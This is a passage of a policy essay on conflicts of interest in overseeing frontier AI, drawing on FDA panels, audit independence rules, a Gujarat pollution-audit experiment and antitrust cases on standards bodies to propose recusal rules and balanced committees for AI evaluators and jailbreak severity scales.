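If an unconflicted member were equally likely to vote either way, odds of 1.5 would mean a 60% chance of a favourable vote and odds of five would mean 83%. A panel of nine unconflicted members would have a 50% chance of producing a majority for the company. Replacing two of them with members of the company's advisory board would raise that chance to about 68%. This fits with Lurie's result, since one or two biased votes change the outcome only when the panel is closely divided. Neither study can show that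 money changed anyone's mind, because companies may recruit advisers who already like their products.

In April 2025, FDA commissioner Martin Makary said the agency would stop drug company employees from serving on its committees wherever the law allowed. They had previously been non-voting representatives. The same year, the FDA began holding discussions with hand-picked experts outside the formal committee system, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. Critics objected that these panels avoided the usual screening. Strict committee rules have little effect if an agency can get its advice from panels they don't cover.

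Officials can also use conflicts of interest as a pretext for removing people. In June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, citing their conflicts. A study published that August found that the share of members who reported a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. An AI regulator should have to name the interest and the rule it breaks before removing a panel member.

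### The European panel

The European Union screens members of its AI scientific panel for conflicts of interest when they join. The panel can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and the AI Act requires every member to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and their declarations of interest are public. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets up the panel, with up to 60 members serving renewable two-year terms. The AI Office must manage any conflicts that arise later.

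Under the European rule, a researcher with a paid post at one AI company could not join the panel, even to advise on another company's model. The FDA might let a similar expert sit on most committees and exclude them from a few meetings. The European rule is simpler and harder to manipulate. But a "provider of AI systems" can be any business that puts its own AI product on the market, so a strict reading would exclude many academics who have founded small companies.

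### Losing the people who know most

The usual objection to strict rules is that they exclude the experts companies want to hire, leaving regulators with less qualified advisers. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to reduce its use of waivers for advisers with conflicts of interest by a quarter over five years. It dropped the requirement in 2012 after complaints that committees could not find enough qualified members.

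The problem is worse in AI because only a few companies build frontier models. Many of the people who understand the safeguards have worked for one of these companies and been paid partly in shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars. A full-time federal official who sells shares to comply with ethics rules can postpone the capital gains tax, which makes it easier for a regulator to recruit such people. Part-time advisers can't postpone the tax, and Congress could usefully extend the concession to them.

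A regulator can learn from experts who have conflicts of interest without giving them a vote. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, admits some of these experts to its meetings as "invited specialists". They answer questions and share what they know, but they cannot take part in the final evaluation or draft the parts of the report that interpret the cancer data. An engineer from a rival company could play the same role on an AI panel. The panel would still need a few independent members with enough technical skill to notice when the specialist was wrong.

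Pham-Kanter's results might also suggest choosing experts with ties to several developers, so that the experts' interests balance. That is riskier in AI than in medicine. A person with equal stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI has little reason to favour either, but has reason to oppose any restriction that could spread to the whole industry.

### Auditors that the client pays

Outside firms that evaluate models can depend on the developers who pay them, as with Scale AI and FrontierMath. Accounting firms have dealt with the same problem for much longer. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so a harsh audit could have cost it about twice the audit fee.

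After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars a listed company's auditor from selling it most other services, such as bookkeeping, the design of its financial systems and legal advice. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. Independent directors, instead of the managers whose accounts are under review, choose the auditor and set its fee. Under separate rules, auditors may not own shares in a client.

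Under these rules, the audited company still pays its auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to please it. The board that Congress created to inspect audit firms found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023. The board deliberately selects risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and not every deficiency results from a wish to please the client.

The international code of ethics for accountants limits how much a firm can depend on one client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have another accountant review its work. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to resign.

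This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from six developers would get about 17% from each and exceed the limit for all of them. It could also work for banks or hospitals that use AI, but the skills needed to test a frontier model are fairly specialised. Changing who pays for the evaluations may be a better solution.

### The experiment in Gujarat

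The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting factories there had to have an environmental audit every year, and they chose and paid the auditor, who sent the results to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the experiment's results.

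They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The factories in one group continued to hire their own auditors. In the other group, 233 factories in all, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
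- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at factories in the first group, so the researchers could check the ordinary audits. The audits found only 7% of factories exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, which suggests they chose numbers that would pass.

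Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a factory met a pollution standard about 29% of the time. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, which would leave them at roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. The difference therefore came from incentives rather than from the kind of people who became auditors.

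The factories responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the factories that had polluted most. Accurate reports gave the regulator a reason to act against these factories, and they seem to have expected it to do so. The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

The researchers made the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have replaced dishonest audits with lazy ones. Pollution is easier to audit than a frontier model, because an engineer can put an instrument in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Repeating an AI evaluator's tests may not reveal that the evaluator chose easy ones.

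Random assignment also requires enough roughly interchangeable auditors. If only three firms can assess biological risks and two of them work for the developer's competitors, only one firm without that conflict remains. A regulator could start by randomly assigning evaluators to the parts of an audit that many firms can do, such as checking records of failed tests, and pay all evaluators from a common fund.

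Companies may resist even that. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit rating agencies, which had given high ratings to risky mortgage investments while the sellers paid their fees. The final law required only a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never adopted the system.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several American proposals would create a profession of AI auditors. An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to check whether an AI system meets set requirements. In Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, the survey of state and federal law includes these measures:

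| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Starts a pilot with up to five verification organisations |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Orders a study of the idea |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department |

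Sources disagree about whether California's bill SB 813 passed. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state passed it in September 2026, with a voluntary system for designating verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it failed, and describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. The two sources may be describing different versions of the bill.

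AI Frontiers' main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as the factories in Gujarat did. AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a model's risks, which would give them a reason to be accurate that a fee does not. But an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, so it has little reason to investigate disasters that would cost far more.

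Kalkar and three colleagues would keep the verification organisations but use a common fund to separate those who pay from those who evaluate. Two of the four work for a company that evaluates AI, and all have ties to organisations in or near the field, so they have some interest in how it develops. The Gujarat results still support separating payment from evaluation.

The federal bill would have the Commerce Department license evaluators, and the department could also restrict the models they evaluate, as it did in June. An evaluator might hesitate to contradict a department that could take away its licence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate non-profit body to accredit and discipline auditors, modelled on the board that inspects accountants. It also proposes disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop developers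 from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Many who wrote the paper work for organisations that test frontier models. These organisations would have to follow the rules but would also gain business if audits became normal.

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Such a standard can help an evaluator refuse bad terms, but a developer can still look for another evaluator that accepts them.

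### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Amazon did not sign it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

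The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm that had helped to design a developer's safeguards could therefore audit them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms may do them, but her description of the gap is accurate. The board committees have a similar weakness. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who will oversee its safety.

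The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

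In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the accord by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that there is already tension over whether these evaluators may publish what they find. Close access helps evaluators notice problems, but those who work beside a developer's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do, and some will hope for a job there.

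Anthropic has also worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, and said in December 2025 that it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use them. If the Sarbanes-Oxley rules applied to AI audits, a firm with that much other business from a developer's products would struggle to qualify as its auditor. Accenture may still do good technical work for Anthropic, but a regulator should not treat the results as neutral.

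The six companies could fix most of this in their contracts before the December deadline. Each could publish its auditor's fee and any other business between them, let the auditor publish its conclusions without the company's approval, and agree not to dismiss the auditor before a fixed term ends except for misconduct. The companies could also pay into one fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, though as competitors they would need legal advice before agreeing on fees.

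### A recusal table

The limits for officials' shares and former employers come from existing American law, extended to cover competitors. The limit for panel members draws on FDA practice, and the limits for evaluators draw on accountancy. The other limits are proposals.

| Person and interest | Threshold | Consequence | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with shares in the developer, the submitter or a main competitor | More than $15,000 in listed companies; any amount in private ones | No part in testing, advice or the decision until the shares are sold | The appointing official, with the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics; published in advance |
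| Official seeking a job with any of these companies | From the start of negotiations | No part in the case | Nobody |
| Official who used to work for one of them | Left within the past year | No part in the case, except to answer written questions if authorised | The agency's ethics official |
| Official who has publicly committed to an outcome | Any such statement before the written result | A colleague decides | Nobody, unless no other official has the legal power |
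| Agency in a legal dispute with the developer | Any open case | Gives evidence only | Nobody |
| Panel member with a paid role at one of these companies | Any payment in the past year | Answers questions as a specialist; no vote | Nobody |
| Panel member with other financial interests | Any interest that is not exempt | No vote without a waiver; no waiver above $50,000 | The official who appointed the panel; published before the vote |
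| Evaluator that owns shares in the developer or a competitor, or sells either of them other services | Any amount | Cannot act as a neutral evaluator | Nobody |
| Evaluator that depends on one developer | More than 15% of income for two years | Outside review of its work; replacement after five years | The body that accredits evaluators |
| Member of an evaluator's staff who used to work for the developer | Left within the past year | Works on other audits | The body that accredits evaluators |
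| Company that submitted the finding | Any interest | Gives evidence and comments on the draft; no part in the rating or response | Nobody |

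## Keeping standards committees from being used against a competitor

Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of a single decision, but the remaining officials will use a severity scale and testing rules written earlier. A company that helped write them can affect a competitor's case without taking part in it. Manufacturers used standards against competitors in this way with boiler parts in the 1970s and electrical wiring in 1980, and both disputes reached the Supreme Court.

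### A letter about boiler safety

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that writes engineering codes, largely through volunteers from industry and government. The codes are advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code, so a device that didn't meet it was hard to sell. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

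McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay so that bubbling water wouldn't set it off needlessly. In early 1971, an important McDonnell & Miller customer switched to Hydrolevel.

The Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, and his colleagues met T. R. Hardin, chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James was the subcommittee's vice-chairman. Hardin worked for an insurance company controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

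Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent the letter. ASME's staff forwarded it, as they usually did, to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's letterhead.

According to the reply, a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. But a device with a delay could still cut off the fuel in time if it was mounted slightly higher. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

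Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James was chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. ASME eventually conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After a newspaper reported the affair in 1974, an ASME committee investigated. It did not discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, except its claim in the lawsuit, for salvage value.

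McDonnell & Miller and the insurance company settled for $800,000 between them. ASME continued the case and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. The Court held that a standards body is liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers do with its apparent authority, even if it neither approved their actions nor gained from them. The Court rejected ASME's argument that it should be liable only for actions it had approved, because that rule would encourage a standards body to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing. The case ended in a settlement of $4.75 million.

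| Step | Safeguard that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| A competitor's executive helped to interpret the rule | Members declare competing products and stay out of questions about them |
| The chairman helped to write the question | Anyone who sends a question must name everybody who worked on it |
| He answered it alone | Two members without a stake approve every reply |
| Salesmen used the reply before Hydrolevel knew of it | The society consults affected companies first and publishes the reply |
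| James helped to word the correction | People outside the subcommittee handle complaints about it |
| The investigation missed James's role | Outside investigators collect every draft and interview its authors |

The first two safeguards depend on people telling the truth about their interests. Consulting Hydrolevel would have worked even if James and Hardin had lied, because its engineers would have spotted the faulty reasoning at once.

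Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and he feared that it would stop answering them. ASME had already begun to publish its written answers and had corrected a few after reviewing them for publication. ASME's *Standards Inquiries, Interpretations and Cases* (2024), a training course, still teaches volunteers how the society approves its interpretations and how to search them.

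These safeguards would have done less to limit James's wider influence, and a company that can shape the code has less need to arrange a misleading reply. In 1973, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping him because he was skilled at getting committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it for the company's market share of more than 70%.

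### A meeting packed with new members

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the most influential electrical code in the United States, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, and in 1978 a manufacturer asked the NFPA to approve plastic conduit as well. An expert panel agreed in December 1979, but the members who attended the 1980 annual meeting would make the final decision.

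According to the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, brought in 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke in the debate.

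The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members supported plastic conduit by 390 to 164. The NFPA's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies, though they had circumvented its rules, had not broken any.

The safety question was real, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a tall building. The jury accepted that Allied Tube genuinely believed, at least in part, that the product was unsafe. But it also found that the company had subverted the process, and it awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

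Allied Tube argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected its conduct, because so many governments turned the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the NFPA was a private body without official authority, and that many of its decision-makers stood to profit from their decisions. Allied Tube had also done more than try to persuade an independent decision-maker, since its recruits cast the deciding votes. The damages covered only the harm the code itself did in the market, not harm from laws that adopted it.

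The company remained free to lobby governments directly and to present accurate scientific evidence to the NFPA. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission had made a similar point to the appeals court in their *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, writing that giving a standards body accurate technical information about a competitor's safety problems would generally be lawful. An AI company can therefore tell a committee that a rival's safeguards are weak, but it takes a legal risk if it fills the committee with its own supporters.

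### What today's rules leave open

The NFPA now lets people vote only if they joined at least 180 days before the meeting (Hoey, 2021, *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*). For the meeting of 25 June 2026, the deadline was 25 December 2025 (NFSA, 2026, *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide*). The rule stops last-minute recruitment, but a company that plans ahead can still pay people to join, and attendance is low enough for this to matter. In 2026, members passed a change to the code for fuel stations by 128 votes to 73 (NFPA, 2026), so 230 recruits would have outnumbered everyone who voted.

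Most standards bodies also try to balance the interests on their committees. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits them, has traditionally expected no single group, such as manufacturers or users, to hold more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee. However, *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply it very differently.

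A committee can meet a numerical limit and still not be balanced between the groups whose interests conflict. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences wrote a training standard for experts who examine disputed documents. Older guidelines had let trainees complete two years' training part-time over four years. Andrew Sulner, a document examiner, complained that the new standard favoured full-time training and that people who had trained full-time dominated the committee. The academy denied both claims. But it couldn't use members' training backgrounds to choose a balanced committee, because it didn't ask about them on its application form.

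Sulner and six others complained in writing in January 2024. In August 2026, ANSI (2026) withdrew its approval of the standard because the academy could not show that it had ever investigated the complaint. The appeal panel took no position on whether one group had dominated the committee, but it stressed that a numerically balanced committee can still be dominated. It also refused to restore the part-time option, because it can rule only on procedure. Anderson (2026), chair of the academy's standards board, announced in *ASB* that the academy will review how it checks for balance and dominance.

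The appeal succeeded, but the ruling came more than two and a half years after the complaint. Several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time. ANSI also requires a check for dominance only after someone with a direct interest complains in writing, so people who never hear about a draft are unlikely to trigger one.

Cost keeps some people off standards committees even when they are welcome. ANSI (2025) encourages standards bodies to involve consumers and has a fund to help, but does not require the bodies to pay for anyone's participation. Unlike a large AI company, a five-person developer probably can't assign an engineer to a committee for a year.

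Other rules cover the organisations that carry out tests. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires laboratories to identify threats to their impartiality, including financial pressure, and to remove or reduce those threats. It does not require independence, so a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection bodies, reserves the label "type A" for bodies that are independent of everyone who designs, supplies or uses what they inspect, and has separate categories for in-house inspectors. A host's testing team could not be type A for a model that the host sells.

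A regulator could require type A independence from anyone who reproduces a finding. But accreditors examine a laboratory's competence and procedures, so an accredited laboratory can still run an easy test that its client chose.

### Who is writing the rules for AI

Anthropic drafted its jailbreak severity scale with partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the Fable 5 dispute, so both sides helped draft the scale. But all four companies share an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, because they all build or host frontier models, and Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

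Anthropic says it also received feedback from the government, and it has invited everyone else to comment by email. Smaller developers, academic researchers and people whom an AI-assisted attack could harm can therefore comment, but they have no committee seat or vote, and Anthropic has announced no way for them to appeal if it ignores their comments.

The scale's first step deserves particular scrutiny because Anthropic wrote it while in a live dispute that it would decide in Anthropic's favour. It gives the lowest rating to any finding that weaker models could match, which was Anthropic's own argument about Amazon's report in June. The principle is reasonable, and Anthropic published the rule under its own name and asked for criticism, whereas Hardin and James hid their part in the letter. But people without a stake in the dispute should confirm the rule before a regulator adopts it.

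Later interpretations of the scale could matter as much as the scale itself. For example, somebody will have to decide whether a model that only verified customers can use counts as "widely available". The answer could move a jailbreak of a competitor's model from the bottom of the scale to near the top. A rival could ask the question in general terms with one particular model in mind, as McDonnell & Miller did.

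The US government's framework for testing models before release is much less open. Officials discussed a draft with companies at the White House on 4 August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, but that the government had no plans to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, added Google to the list and cited a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be true if some companies attended only part of the meeting.

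| Question | Severity scale | US testing framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Anthropic, with industry partners | Federal officials, who showed companies a draft |
| Could outsiders read the draft? | Yes | No |
| How could they comment? | By email to Anthropic | No public process |
| Does any rule limit one group's influence? | None announced | None announced |
| Is there an appeal? | None announced | None announced |

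Under the framework, developers can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. It reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, though Nolan's source said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Smaller and open-source developers worry that the framework will entrench the largest companies. Customers may prefer a closed model that they think the government has approved, and some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Others expect the omission to help smaller companies catch up, because they will face fewer obstacles. People outside the process can't tell which outcome is more likely without reading the rules.

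Keeping the exact tests secret is justified, since publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass them. But the government should publish which models the framework covers, how a developer can challenge a decision, and which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. Any rivals or hosts on that list may see a competitor's product before its customers do.

Antitrust law offers excluded companies little help here. The companies at the White House were trying to influence a government, which the right to petition protects, so *Allied Tube* would probably not apply to them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires federal advisory committees to be balanced and mostly open to the public, but it generally doesn't cover meetings where companies give only their individual views. The process would therefore open up only if the government chose to open it or Congress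 required it to.

### Letting companies draft without letting them decide

Companies should still do much of the drafting. They know how their safeguards fail, and only they and their hosts can see how customers and attackers use the models. They will also have to apply the result, and they probably won't use a scale that their engineers consider unworkable. The boiler code was about 18,000 pages long, and few governments could have written it without industry volunteers.

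A broader committee should make the final decision. Suppose companies that build or host frontier models can hold at most a third of the seats, and a rule needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. On a committee of 24, those companies would have at most eight votes, so they could not pass a rule alone and would need at least one other member to block one. The other members could come from smaller developers, security teams, universities and public bodies, with a common fund to pay those who can't afford to attend.

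Members should declare their employers and their employers' investments. Otherwise a security firm that belongs to a large host could take a seat meant for an independent expert. Companies with large stakes in one another should count as a single group, with a lower cap on their combined seats.

The committee could also test each proposed change on past findings. If a new rule leaves the ratings of most of 50 past jailbreaks unchanged but raises the ratings of six from the same developer, the members who proposed it should explain why. There may be a good technical reason, but the committee should publish it before the vote, along with its replies to the main objections.

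NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already has a suitable procedure. Its *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) allow NIST's information technology laboratory to develop standards under ANSI's rules by canvass, sending a draft to a list of interested parties for a vote. NIST would have to publish the list and let people ask to join it, because whoever chooses the voters can influence the result.

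A canvass can take many months, so a regulator could use a provisional scale in the meantime that expires after, say, six months. The regulator should answer questions about the scale directly instead of passing them to the companies that drafted it. Before each answer takes effect, it should allow a few days for responses from every developer whose rating could change.
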